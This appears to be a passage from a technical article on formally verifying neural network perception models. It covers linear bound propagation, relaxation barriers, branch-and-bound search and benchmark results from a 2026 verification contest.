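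A lower bound on $f$ uses the lower lines, so it depends on the choice of $\alpha$. Keeping both lower sides of the triangle, $\alpha=0$ and $\alpha=1$, would be tighter, but the number of constraints could grow very quickly, because the alternatives in each layer multiply with those in the next. CROWN and DeepPoly therefore keep only the line that gives the smaller area, which is $\alpha=1$ if $u>-l$ and $\alpha=0$ if $u<-l$. In the example $u=-l$, so the areas are equal; DeepPoly takes $\alpha=0$ and obtains $f\ge 0$, while CROWN takes $\alpha=1$ and obtains $f\ge z_1+z_2=2x_1\ge-2$.

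Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of this choice by comparing CROWN with an earlier method, Fast-Lin. Fast-Lin uses the same upper line but makes the lower line parallel to it, as a zonotope does. On two large image classifiers, CROWN's adaptive choice increased the perturbation size that they could certify by 19 to 26%.

### Tuning the slopes

Any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a program can search for the best one. α-CROWN, from Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, does this by gradient steps, much as one trains a network, and resets any slope that leaves the range from 0 to 1. If both slopes in the example equal $\alpha$, the lower bound is

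$$f\ge\alpha z_1+\alpha z_2=2\alpha x_1\ge-2\alpha .$$

Lowering $\alpha$ from CROWN's value of 1 in steps of 0.25 raises the lower bound from −2 to −1.5, −1, −0.5 and 0, the true minimum. The search can stop at any time because every intermediate bound is valid.

Tuning can also lower an upper bound. If the second unit had the weight −1, the output would be $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)$, and its upper bound would use the lower line of the second unit:

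$$0.5z_1+1-\alpha z_2=(0.5-\alpha)x_1+(0.5+\alpha)x_2+1 .$$

The maximum of this expression is 3 for $\alpha=1$ and 2 for any $\alpha$ up to 0.5, and 2 is the true maximum.

In the original example, however, both weights are positive, so the upper bound uses only upper lines and does not depend on $\alpha$. A different upper line would not help either, because any valid line must be at least 0 at $z=-2$ and at least 2 at $z=2$, and therefore lies on or above the present one between those points. In a deeper network, better slopes in early layers could still narrow the limits $l$ and $u$ of later units, which would lower their upper lines. Here the limits −2 and 2 are already exact, so the bound stays at 3.

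For fixed $l$ and $u$, the best slopes give the same bound as a linear program over all the triangles, because the slopes correspond to the variables of the program's dual (an equivalent problem in which variables and constraints swap roles). Xu and colleagues found that α-CROWN can give a tighter bound than the linear program in practice, because it adjusts the hidden limits along with the output bound, whereas the linear program keeps them fixed.

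### The limit on relaxing one neuron at a time

Zonotopes, approximate star sets, CROWN and α-CROWN all give a bound of 3 at best. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed why in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. All these methods enclose the graph of each ReLU in a separate convex region, and for given $l$ and $u$ none can give a tighter bound than the triangle. A large family of methods based on dual problems has the same limit.

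The input (1, 0) shows why. Both units receive 1 and should output 1. But the triangle contains the points (−2, 0) and (2, 2), so it also contains (1, 1.5), a mixture of one quarter of the first and three quarters of the second. This mixture is possible for either unit alone, since each can receive any value from −2 to 2, but not for both at once. If each unit received 2 in three quarters of the mixture, both would receive 2 in at least half of it, which is impossible because $z_1=z_2=2$ requires $x_1=2$. Constraints on one unit at a time cannot rule out both units outputting 1.5, so they allow an output of 1.5 + 1.5 = 3.

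Salman and colleagues then measured how much the limit matters. They solved the best linear program for every hidden unit of many small networks, using more than 22 CPU-years on a 1,000-node cluster. One network was a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 units, trained on attacked images to make it more robust. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, an attack caused errors on 15.9% of the test images. A complete solver with an hour per image showed that the true share was between 16.3% and 34.4%. The best single-neuron relaxation guaranteed only that it was at most 61.6%, and a fast method of the same family gave a bound of 71.3%. The extra computation therefore lowered the bound by about ten percentage points, but left it at least 27 points above the true share.

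The gap was much smaller for a network of the same size trained with such bounds. The true share was 14.5%, while the best relaxation gave 17.2% and the fast method 18.3%. The barrier is thus mild for networks trained for verification, but a serious problem for other networks.

### Relaxing several neurons together

To get below 3, a method has to use the fact that $z_1+z_2=2x_1$ cannot exceed 2. Singh, Ganvir and colleagues, in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification* (2019), do this with a method called k-ReLU, which relaxes groups of $k$ units jointly. It first bounds sums and differences of the units' inputs, such as $z_1+z_2$ and $z_1-z_2$. Then it goes through the $2^k$ patterns of active and inactive units in the group and computes the smallest convex region that contains all of them. For the two units here, the result includes a new constraint:

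$$2y_1+2y_2-z_1-z_2\le 2 .$$

Since $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)-z=|z|$, this is the statement that $|z_1|+|z_2|\le 2$, which holds because the possible pairs $(z_1,z_2)$ form a diamond with corners at distance 2 from the centre. It follows that

$$f=y_1+y_2\le 1+\tfrac12(z_1+z_2)=1+x_1\le 2 .$$

The bound is exact and proves the specification.

On a digit classifier with nine layers of 200 units, joint relaxation of pairs shrank the box of possible outputs from a volume of $4.5\times10^{14}$ to $5.1\times10^{7}$, and groups of three reduced it to $3.0\times10^{5}$. The box has ten dimensions, one per digit, so its average side became about five times shorter with pairs and about eight times shorter with groups of three.

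*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gives another way to get a bound below 3 while still handling one neuron at a time. It relaxes the ReLU together with the weighted sum before it, using the limits on each input to that sum. In the example, the first unit then satisfies $y_1\le 1+x_2$ because $x_1$ is at most 1, and the second satisfies $y_2\le 1-x_2$ for the same reason. Adding them gives $f\le 2$. So, strictly speaking, Salman's limit applies only to methods that relax the ReLU as a function of a single number.

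One might hope that large enough groups would make the bounds exact for every network. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, proved that they do not, even if a method relaxes all units of a layer together in the best possible way. Their counterexample has two inputs between −1 and 1, and its first layer computes

$$u_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1-1.5x_2-0.5),\qquad u_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1+1.5x_2-0.5).$$

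The remaining layers compute $|u_1-1|+|u_2-1|$. The input (−1, −1) gives $u=(2,0)$ and the input (−1, 1) gives $u=(0,2)$. Any convex region that contains these two points also contains their midpoint, (1, 1). No input gives (1, 1), but the constraints of later layers cannot exclude it, and the output there is 0. So the method's lower bound is at most 0, while the true minimum is 1. Increasing the weights in the last layer can make this error arbitrarily large.

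This failure occurs only in networks with at least two layers of ReLUs. With one layer, as in the worked example, the output is a linear function of the relaxed units, and a linear function has the same maximum on a set as on the smallest convex region containing it. Relaxing several layers together does not solve the problem in general. Mao and colleagues showed that, for a method that relaxes any fixed share of the layers below 100% together, one can insert enough layers that merely copy their input to keep the two critical parts of the network from being relaxed together. They formalised their proofs in the proof checker Lean.

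Mao and colleagues also found that joint relaxations have advantages over single-neuron relaxation. One example is the maximum network in its shorter form, $x_2+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$, with inputs between 0 and 1. The triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5, and no ReLU network for this function has exact triangle bounds. Joint constraints on the ReLU and $x_2$ give exactly 1. More generally, any ReLU network can be rewritten so that the best layer-by-layer relaxation becomes exact. The construction in the proof has no practical use, because it clips the output to its true range, which would have to be known already. Mao and colleagues recommend using joint relaxations within a search that splits the problem into cases. In such a search, joint relaxations never need more cases than single-neuron ones and sometimes need exponentially fewer.

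### Time and memory

For a network with $m$ fully connected layers of $n$ units each, and no more than $n$ inputs, the costs grow roughly as follows.

| Method | Range of $f$ in the example | Time | Storage besides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0 to 4 | $mn^2$ | Two limits per unit |
| Zonotope | −1 to 3 | $m^2n^3$ | One coefficient per unit of the current layer and noise term, up to $mn^2$ |
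| Star set, approximate | 0 to 3 | As for zonotopes, plus up to two linear programs per unit | As for zonotopes, plus the constraints |
| Star set, exact | 0 to 2 | Up to $2^{mn}$ sets | Up to $2^{mn}$ sets |
| DeepPoly | 0 to 3 | $m^2n^3$ | A few matrices of $n^2$ coefficients |
| CROWN | −2 to 3 | $m^2n^3$ | A few matrices of $n^2$ coefficients |
| α-CROWN | 0 to 3 | $m^2n^3$ per gradient step | As for CROWN, plus the slopes and gradients |
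| k-ReLU with $k=2$ | 0 to 2 | $2^k$ cases per group, each with a cost that can grow exponentially in $k$ | Joint constraints for each group |

Doubling the width of every layer thus makes CROWN about eight times slower, and doubling the depth makes it four times slower. The factor $m^2$ arises because every layer needs its own pass back to the input. In tests by Zhang and colleagues on a single processor thread, CROWN took an average of 17 seconds per image for a network with seven layers of 1,024 units and 49 seconds for one with six layers of 2,048. Singh and colleagues report that DeepZ took an average of 133 seconds for a network with 88,500 hidden units. α-CROWN repeats the calculation many times, but it runs well on graphics processors, and Xu and colleagues report that it is 10 to 100 times faster than solving a linear program.

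Memory use depends heavily on the perturbation set. If all 921,600 of the runway camera's input values can vary independently, a zonotope for a fully connected first layer of only 1,000 units needs 921.6 million coefficients, or 3.7 gigabytes in 32-bit numbers. It needs only 1,000 coefficients if just the overall brightness varies. Vorobyov and Ilyushin found that α-CROWN's slopes take up more memory than the weights when a verifier also splits the problem into cases.

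### Max pooling, softmax and attention

Many perception networks contain operations other than weighted sums and ReLUs. Average pooling, which replaces a small window of values with their mean, is linear and causes no loss. Max pooling keeps the largest value in the window. Intervals handle it easily, since the largest value lies between the largest lower limit and the largest upper limit. For methods based on linear constraints, Salman and colleagues discuss a pair of bounds of the form

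$$\sum_k(z_k-u_k)+\max_k u_k\ \le\ \max_k z_k\ \le\ \sum_k(z_k-l_k)+\max_k l_k .$$

These bounds are valid but not the tightest possible. With four values between 0 and 1, the upper bound can reach 4, although the maximum is at most 1. The constant $\max_k u_k$ is often a better upper bound, and the value with the largest lower limit is often a better lower bound. If one value is certain to be the largest, pooling copies it and the bound is exact. A verifier can also replace the maximum of two values with the maximum network and apply any of the ReLU methods, repeating the step for larger windows.

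Softmax turns scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$ into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\ne i}e^{s_j-s_i}} .$$

A verifier can leave out a softmax at the end of a classifier, because the largest score always gets the largest $p_i$, but it has to bound a softmax inside the network. Each $p_i$ rises with $s_i$ and falls with every other score. If each score $s_j$ lies between $l_j$ and $u_j$, then $p_i$ is largest when $s_i=u_i$ and $s_j=l_j$ for all $j \neq i$. For two scores between 0 and 1, each $p_i$ lies between about 0.27 and 0.73.

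Verifiers that use linear bounds split softmax into exponentials, a sum and a reciprocal. The exponential and the reciprocal both curve upwards over the relevant inputs, so each lies below the chord between its end points and above any of its tangents. Zhang and colleagues also use chords and tangents to bound sigmoid and tanh. The two lines are close together for narrow intervals, but if a score can lie anywhere between 0 and 10, the exponential's chord is at about 11,000 at the midpoint, where the true value is 148.

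An attention layer computes, for each part $i$ of the image, a weighted average of vectors $v_j$ from all parts:

$$o_i=\sum_j p_{ij}v_j,\qquad s_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt d},$$

where $p_{i1},p_{i2},\dots$ are the softmax of the scores $s_{i1},s_{i2},\dots$. The vectors $q_i$, $k_j$ and $v_j$ are linear functions of the layer's input, and $d$ is the length of $q_i$. What is new here is the multiplication of two uncertain numbers, which happens once in the scores and again in the average. If $a$ lies between $l_a$ and $u_a$ and $b$ between $l_b$ and $u_b$, then $(a-l_a)(b-l_b)\ge 0$ and $(u_a-a)(b-l_b)\ge 0$. Multiplying out gives linear bounds on the product:

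$$l_b a+l_a b-l_a l_b\ \le\ ab\ \le\ l_b a+u_a b-u_a l_b .$$

Ladner and colleagues report that the library behind α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 contest, supports max pooling and Transformers, which are networks built from attention layers. Tumlin and colleagues list max pooling but not attention among the layers for NNV3.

Attention bounds loosen quickly because the quantities being multiplied depend on each other. Suppose two parts of an image have scores between 0 and 1 and scalar values $v_1$ and $v_2$ between 1 and 2. If intervals bound each product of weight and value separately, the resulting range for the weighted average is 0.54 to 2.92. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so the average must lie between 1 and 2. A verifier that adds this fact as a separate bound recovers the correct range.

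## Proving or refuting a property by search

In the worked example, the single-neuron methods could only show that $f\le 3$, so a verifier using them returns "unknown" for the specification $f\le 2.5$, even though the specification holds. To prove it, the verifier can split the problem into cases. Because splitting takes a lot of computation, verifiers usually try two faster steps first. They attack the network, which may produce a counterexample within seconds, and they compute bounds once for the whole perturbation set. They start the search only if neither step settles the specification.

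### Attacking before proving

The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). Let $g(x)$ measure how far the output is from meeting the specification, for instance the highest wrong score minus the score of the correct class. From a starting image in an $L_\infty$ ball, the attack repeats the step

$$x\leftarrow\mathrm{clip}\big(x+\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla g(x))\big).$$

It moves every entry by a small amount $\eta$ in the direction that increases $g$, and the clip function then moves any entry that has left the perturbation set back to the set's edge.

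Suppose the specification for the example network were $f\le 1.5$, which is false. An attack that starts at (0.1, 0.5), where only the first unit is active and $f=x_1+x_2$, increases both inputs until it reaches a counterexample at (1, 1), where $f=2$. An attack that starts at (−0.5, 0.1) cannot move, because both units are inactive and the gradient is zero. Attacks therefore usually start from several random points. Every attack on $f\le 2.5$ fails, but failed attacks alone do not prove that the specification holds.

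Ladner and colleagues describe SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal contest entry that runs PGD, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and returns "unknown" if none succeeds. Another entry, Agate, runs its attack and proof search in parallel.

Failed attacks also help in judging a verifier, because certified accuracy cannot exceed the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the attack cannot break. In *Beta-CROWN*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) proved a small convolutional digit classifier robust on 72.7% of 1,000 images, while the upper limit from PGD was 73.2%, leaving only 0.5% of the images undecided. For a fully connected network with eight layers of 100 units, the figures were 62.0% and 82.0%, leaving 20% undecided.

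### Why the search can take so long

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) stated in *Reluplex* that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is quick to check, but no known algorithm can always find one or rule one out in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network. Such an algorithm could also be used to solve every other problem in NP in polynomial time, including many scheduling and routing problems.

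The argument shows that a verifier could solve 3-SAT, a logic puzzle already known to be NP-complete. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. The translation into a network uses one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not $x$" becomes $1-x$. A clause whose three parts have the values $t_1,t_2,t_3$ becomes

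$$1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-t_1-t_2-t_3),$$

which is 1 if at least one part is true and 0 otherwise. The network adds up the results for all $m$ clauses. If the specification forbids an output of $m$, a counterexample is exactly a solution of the puzzle.

The remaining difficulty is to exclude inputs between 0 and 1, which linear constraints on the input cannot do. Katz and colleagues added a small piece of network for each input and restricted its output, but Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, showed that every input between 0 and 1 passes this test. The error matters: if all inputs are 0.5, the three parts of each clause add up to 1.5, so every clause counts as true and even an unsolvable puzzle appears to have a solution. Sälzer and Lange repaired the proof by requiring

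$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac12-x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac12)-\tfrac12=0 .$$

The left side equals $|x-\tfrac12|-\tfrac12$, which is zero only for 0 and 1.

They also proved that the problem remains this hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. It can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit. A ReLU is linear if the bounds show that it is always active or always inactive, so only the undecided ReLUs count towards this limit. Tight bounds therefore shorten the search even when they do not prove the specification themselves.

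### Encoding a ReLU with a yes-or-no variable

One way to run the search is to hand it to a general solver for mixed-integer programs, which are linear programs in which some variables must be whole numbers. Sälzer and Lange describe the standard encoding. For a ReLU with input $z$ between $l<0$ and $u>0$ and output $y$, it uses an extra variable $s$ and a switch $\delta$:

$$z=y-s,\qquad 0\le y\le u(1-\delta),\qquad 0\le s\le -l\,\delta,\qquad \delta\in\{0,1\}.$$

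The encoding is exact. If $\delta=0$, then $s=0$ and $y=z$, so the unit is active. If $\delta=1$, then $y=0$ and $z=-s$, so the unit is inactive.

The solver first lets $\delta$ take any value between 0 and 1. Eliminating $s$ and $\delta$ then gives $y\le u(z-l)/(u-l)$, the upper side of the triangle from the previous section. In the worked example, the solver therefore starts from the bound 3 and has to branch on the switches. The encoding is still valid with looser limits than $l$ and $u$, but the search starts from a worse bound. With −100 and 100 instead of −2 and 2, the first bound in the example would be 101. α,β-CROWN, which uses mixed-integer programming for smaller networks, therefore computes tight limits for the hidden units beforehand.

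### Postponing the splits

One part of a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver chooses between logical alternatives, such as a ReLU being active or inactive, and another checks whether the resulting arithmetic constraints have a solution. If the solver tried every combination, a network with 300 ReLUs could require $2^{300}$ checks.

Reluplex, a solver by Katz and colleagues, avoids many of these choices by temporarily allowing a ReLU's output not to match its input. Take the network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ with $x$ between 0 and 1, and ask whether its output can be at least 0.5. Reluplex starts with all values at 0 and raises the network's output to 0.5 by setting the first ReLU's output to 0.5. That ReLU's input is still 0, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5, which makes $x=0.5$. The second ReLU's input is now −0.5, so its output of 0 is correct, and Reluplex has found an answer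 without splitting. It splits a ReLU only after repairing it five times.

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks that advise drones how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 ReLUs. The inputs are five measurements, such as distance and speed, so these are not perception networks. Reluplex answered each of eight simple questions within 93 seconds, while the commercial solver Gurobi answered three within four hours and four general SMT solvers answered at most two each. Splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to decide all the others. Harder properties took hours. Reluplex needed 11 hours to find one counterexample, which confirmed a fault that simulations had also revealed.

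### Branch and bound

Most current verifiers use branch and bound with fast bound propagation. They first compute a bound for the whole problem. If the bound is too weak, they pick an undecided ReLU and split the problem into two cases, one where the unit is active and one where it is inactive. They then bound each case separately and split again where necessary.

In the worked example, the verifier may start by splitting the first unit, whose input is $z_1=x_1+x_2$. If $z_1<0$, this unit outputs 0, so $f=\mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)\le 0.5z_2+1\le 2$, which proves the case. If $z_1\ge 0$, the unit outputs $z_1$, and

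$$f\le z_1+0.5z_2+1=1.5x_1+0.5x_2+1\le 3 .$$

The bound is still 3 because at (1, 1) the second unit receives 0, but its upper line allows an output of 1. So this case needs a second split, on the sign of $z_2=x_1-x_2$. Three cases then cover every input:

| Case | $f$ in this case | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1+x_2<0$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ | 2 |
| $x_1+x_2\ge0$ and $x_1-x_2\ge0$ | $2x_1$ | 2 |
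| $x_1+x_2\ge0$ and $x_1-x_2<0$ | $x_1+x_2$ | 2 |

All three bounds are below 2.5, so the verifier returns "proved".

### Carrying the split constraints inside the bounds

These cases closed although the bounds ignored conditions such as $x_1-x_2\ge 0$, but often the conditions are essential. Suppose the verifier must compute a lower bound on $f$ when both units are active. Then $f=2x_1$, which has a minimum of −2 over the whole square, at $x_1=-1$. But $x_1=-1$ would make $z_1+z_2=-2$, so the units could not both be active.

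Older verifiers gave such conditions to a linear-program solver, which is slow. β-CROWN, the method of Wang and colleagues, builds them into bound propagation. Since $z_1$ and $z_2$ are at least 0 in this case, subtracting non-negative multiples of them can only lower the expression:

$$f\ge 2x_1-\beta_1z_1-\beta_2z_2\qquad\text{for all }\beta_1,\beta_2\ge 0 .$$

With both multipliers at 0, the bound is −2. At 0.5, the right side becomes $x_1$, which is at least −1, and at 1 it becomes 0, the true minimum. The method tunes the multipliers and the slopes $\alpha$ together by gradient steps.

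The multipliers also let the verifier detect impossible cases. If $x_1$ could only lie between −1 and −0.1, the two units could never both be active. Setting both multipliers to $\beta$ makes the right side $2(1-\beta)x_1$. For $\beta > 1$, this is at least $0.2(\beta-1)$, so the lower bound grows without limit as $\beta$ increases. That can only happen if the case contains no inputs, so the verifier can discard it. Plain CROWN cannot detect such cases, and Wang and colleagues note that combining it with splitting does not give a complete verifier.

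They compared several verifiers on 100 properties of a classifier for small colour photographs, with a limit of one hour per property:

| Verifier | Average time | Average number of branches | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIPplanet (mixed-integer programming) | 2,850 s | not reported | 68% |
| BaBSR (branch and bound with linear programs) | 2,368 s | 1,021 | 36% |
| β-CROWN with BaBSR's splitting rule | 226 s | 509,609 | 6% |
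| β-CROWN with the FSB splitting rule | 118 s | 208,018 | 3% |

With the same splitting rule, β-CROWN examined about 500 times as many branches as BaBSR in a tenth of the time. Its bounds take little computation, and it processes many branches at once on a graphics processor. Some of the speed-up comes from hardware, since the older results were taken from their developers' publications rather than rerun. The last two rows show how much it matters which ReLU is split. BaBSR's rule estimates how much each split would improve the bound, whereas FSB uses such an estimate to pick the best few candidates, then computes bounds for them before choosing.

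Splitting also beat the joint relaxations of the previous section on a digit classifier with five layers of 100 units. CROWN proved 16.0% of 1,000 images robust, the k-ReLU method 44.1%, and β-CROWN with splitting 69.9%, in a third of k-ReLU's average time. (For this small network, β-CROWN also used mixed-integer programming to tighten some hidden limits.)

A verifier can save time by computing bounds for only some cases. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* that bounds nearly always improve from one split to the next. Their tool, BMiner, therefore moves down the tree of cases in growing steps, fixing several ReLUs at once. When it reaches a case it can prove, it searches back up the path for the largest case it can prove. On 500 problems with digits and small photographs, this reduced the average time by 17 to 30%.

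### Splitting inputs or neurons

A verifier can cut the range of an input in half instead of splitting a ReLU. For $f\le 2.5$, cutting at $x_1=0$ proves the left half with an upper bound of 1.33, but the right half's bound of 2.67 is too high to prove the property. Cutting the right half at $x_2=0$ gives two boxes with a bound of exactly 2.5, so this proof also has three cases.

The three cases from neuron splitting also prove the tighter specification $f\le 2$, but input splitting with the same linear bounds never does. The box that contains the corner (1, 1) always contains inputs on both sides of the line $x_1=x_2$, so the second ReLU stays undecided there. If that box has sides of 0.1, the bound is 2.05. The bound gets closer to 2 as the box shrinks but never reaches it.

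Input splitting also narrows the limits in every layer at once and works for any activation function. It is practical when few input quantities can vary, as in the collision-avoidance networks. Halving each of five inputs gives 32 boxes, but halving each of the 3,072 entries of a small colour photograph gives $2^{3072}$. The contest verifier PyRAT therefore splits inputs on smaller problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks, while another entry, CORA, splits both. Even a large image has only one range to split if only its overall brightness can change.

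### Cutting planes

A cutting plane is an additional linear constraint that every actual output of the network satisfies but some points of the relaxation violate. An example is the joint constraint from the previous section, which was enough to prove $f\le 2.5$ without any splits.

Cuts can come from a mixed-integer solver, as in GCP-CROWN, or from the search itself, as in BICCOS. Suppose a verifier has proved the case in which units 3 and 7 are active and unit 9 is inactive. Any remaining counterexample must differ in at least one of these states. In terms of the switches,

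$$(1-\delta_3)+(1-\delta_7)+\delta_9\le 2 .$$

This constraint can tighten the bounds of cases elsewhere in the search.

*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on the same networks. For one digit classifier, β-CROWN proved 71.0% of the images robust, GCP-CROWN 71.5% and BICCOS 76.0%, close to the upper limit of 76.5%. For a larger classifier of colour photographs, the figures were 47.0%, 49.5% and 51.0%, far below the limit of 65.0%. With BICCOS, the average time per proved image rose from 4.3 to 6.9 seconds for the digit classifier and from 8.3 to 10.8 seconds for the photograph classifier.

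### Learning from conflicts

When an SMT solver finds a combination of choices that cannot lead to a solution, it records that combination as a conflict. For example, if $x_1$ lies between −1 and −0.1, the solver can record that the two units of the worked example are never both active. Whenever it later assumes that one unit is active, it can set the other to inactive without a split. Reluplex also used conflicts to undo several splits at once. If it had made eight nested splits and found a contradiction that followed from the fifth, it could undo the last three together. NeuralSAT, another verifier in the contest, combines systematic conflict learning with bounds on the network's values.

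Verifiers normally discard conflicts when they finish checking a specification. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, reuse them in later queries about the same network. This is sound if the new query's inputs and forbidden outputs are contained in those of the earlier query. A conflict found at $\varepsilon=0.02$ therefore remains valid at 0.01, but may not hold at 0.03.

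They added this to the verifier Marabou and used it to find the largest $\varepsilon$ at which a digit classifier is robust around a given image, trying one value after another. The average time fell from 316 to 234 seconds, and the number of images solved within the time limit rose from 160 to 185 out of 1,000. The gain is limited in this task because after a successful proof the search moves on to a larger $\varepsilon$, where the conflicts from that proof no longer apply.

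Reuse helped more with input splitting, because each half of a set lies inside the original set. On 491 questions from a project to certify a spacecraft docking controller, the average time fell from 84 to 44 seconds. A third test looked for the pixels that determine a traffic-sign classifier's answer. Reuse hardly changed the final result there, reducing the average number of pixels from 849 to 844.

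### Discarding inputs that cannot fail

Zhou and colleagues use bounds that the verifier has already computed to shrink the region it still has to search. In the worked example, CROWN's first pass gives $f\le x_1+2$. An input can only violate $f\le 2.5$ if $x_1+2>2.5$, so the verifier can discard every input with $x_1\le 0.5$, three quarters of the square. In the remaining part, $z_1$ and $z_2$ lie between −0.5 and 2, and the upper lines give

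$$f\le 0.8(z_1+0.5)+0.8(z_2+0.5)=1.6x_1+0.8\le 2.4 .$$

This proves the specification without a split.

Clip-and-Verify has a fast version that uses constraints to shrink the input box and a more thorough one that applies them directly to the bounds on individual hidden units. Conditions from neuron splits can also serve as constraints. The thorough version solves a small optimisation problem for each bound. This took 0.0028 seconds per round on a graphics processor, compared with 2.47 seconds for Gurobi at similar accuracy.

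Zhou and colleagues added the method to α,β-CROWN and tested it with input splitting on three sets of problems. On the controller stability problems, the thorough version cut the number of cases by 96%, from 142 million to 5.3 million, but cut the time by only 27%, from 115 to 84 seconds. On the collision-avoidance networks, the fast version needed more cases than the thorough one but less time (150 seconds against 169), and both were faster than the original 281 seconds. On networks for computer systems such as databases, the thorough version halved the number of cases but increased the time from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds. The number of cases is therefore a poor measure of progress without the time per case.

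The thorough version of clipping helped most on a very hard problem, checking the stability of a simulated drone over a large range of states. α,β-CROWN had not finished after three days without clipping, but it took 58 hours with the fast version and 22 hours with the thorough one.

The gains were smaller for image classifiers, where the verifier splits neurons. On 200 problems with colour photographs from 100 classes, adding the method to BICCOS raised the number of proofs from 121 to 131. At most 168 of the specifications can be true, so the verifier failed to prove up to 37 true ones in the time allowed.

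## How large a perception network can be verified

Parameter count is a poor guide to whether a verifier can handle a network. In the 2026 contest, α,β-CROWN proved a property of a network with 138 million parameters in nine seconds but ran out of time on networks with fewer than 80,000. The result depends at least as much on how many input values may vary and by how much, how many ReLUs the verifier cannot establish as always active or always inactive, and how the developers trained the network.

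### The rules of the contest

Each instance in the contest consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets its time limits, which normally add up to at most six hours. According to Ladner and colleagues, a correct proof or valid counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing. Guessing therefore gains points on average only if more than 15 in 16 guesses are correct. Faster answers earn no bonus.

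Teams choose among three rented machines of equal cost. One has 64 virtual processors and no graphics processor, and the other two have graphics processors with 16 and 24 gigabytes of memory respectively. Ten of the thirteen verifiers ran on the 24-gigabyte machine. Developers supply the settings for their own tools, so the results show what experts can achieve, and ordinary users may achieve less.

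α,β-CROWN won with 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track solved. This 94% is not a success rate for vision, since almost a third of the instances concern small networks that classify sentences. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

### Results on images

The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on the main image benchmarks. It leaves out benchmarks, such as MetaRoom, in which a camera movement or an image generator defines the inputs.

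| Benchmark | Parameters | Input values that vary | Average time limit | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, two ResNets | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet, one ResNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Certified training, six convolutional networks | not stated | 3,072 or more | 360 s | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| CORA, fully connected networks | 0.6–1.1 million | 784–3,072 | 30 s | 25 | 127 | 28 |
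| Two small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Reduced YOLO detector | not stated | 8,112 | 300 s | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Traffic signs, three binarised networks | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 1–150,528 | 1,200 s | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CCTSDB detector | 100,000 | 2 | 350 s | 11 | 28 | 0 |
| Collins Aerospace | 1.8 million | 1.2 million | 3,600 s | 0 | 6 | 0 |

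CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet are collections of small photographs with 100 and 200 classes respectively. A ResNet is a convolutional network with shortcuts that add the input of a group of layers to that group's output.

None of these rows gives a network's certified accuracy, because the designers selected the instances. For the two ResNet benchmarks, they removed every image that plain CROWN could prove, and for CIFAR-100 they deliberately kept about 18% with known counterexamples. For the transformers, they also removed every image on which a strong attack succeeded, so nobody refuted any of the remaining instances. The certified-training benchmark contains 18 instances that α,β-CROWN had failed to solve in 1,000 seconds.

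The α,β-CROWN team proposed the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet, transformer and YOLO benchmarks, which could favour its own verifier. However, Vibecheck came close to α,β-CROWN on all four, solving 158, 178, 111 and 64 instances respectively.

Training also makes some of these networks easier to verify than ordinary ones. The CIFAR-100 ResNets' designers used CROWN's bounds during training. The YOLO detector's designers replaced most of the original network with a much smaller one, reduced the image to 52 × 52 pixels, and trained the result on adversarial images. The 66 proofs for this detector are therefore not evidence about the detectors used in cars.

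### Why VGG-16 was provable

VGG-16 classifies photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. Its input has 150,528 values, three for each of 224 × 224 pixels. A proof for all 18 instances does not show that verifiers can now handle ordinary ImageNet classifiers.

The specifications allow changes to anything from one pixel to the whole image, but Ladner and colleagues do not state how large the changes are, how many instances allow changes to only a few pixels, or whether the designer filtered the instances by difficulty. Without the size of the changes, readers cannot compare the proofs with those for other networks.

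α,β-CROWN took 9 to 26 seconds on each of the first fifteen instances, but 1,051 to 1,103 seconds on each of the last three, not far below the time limit. Vibecheck solved only one of those three, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT solved none. These three are probably the instances in which many pixels vary.

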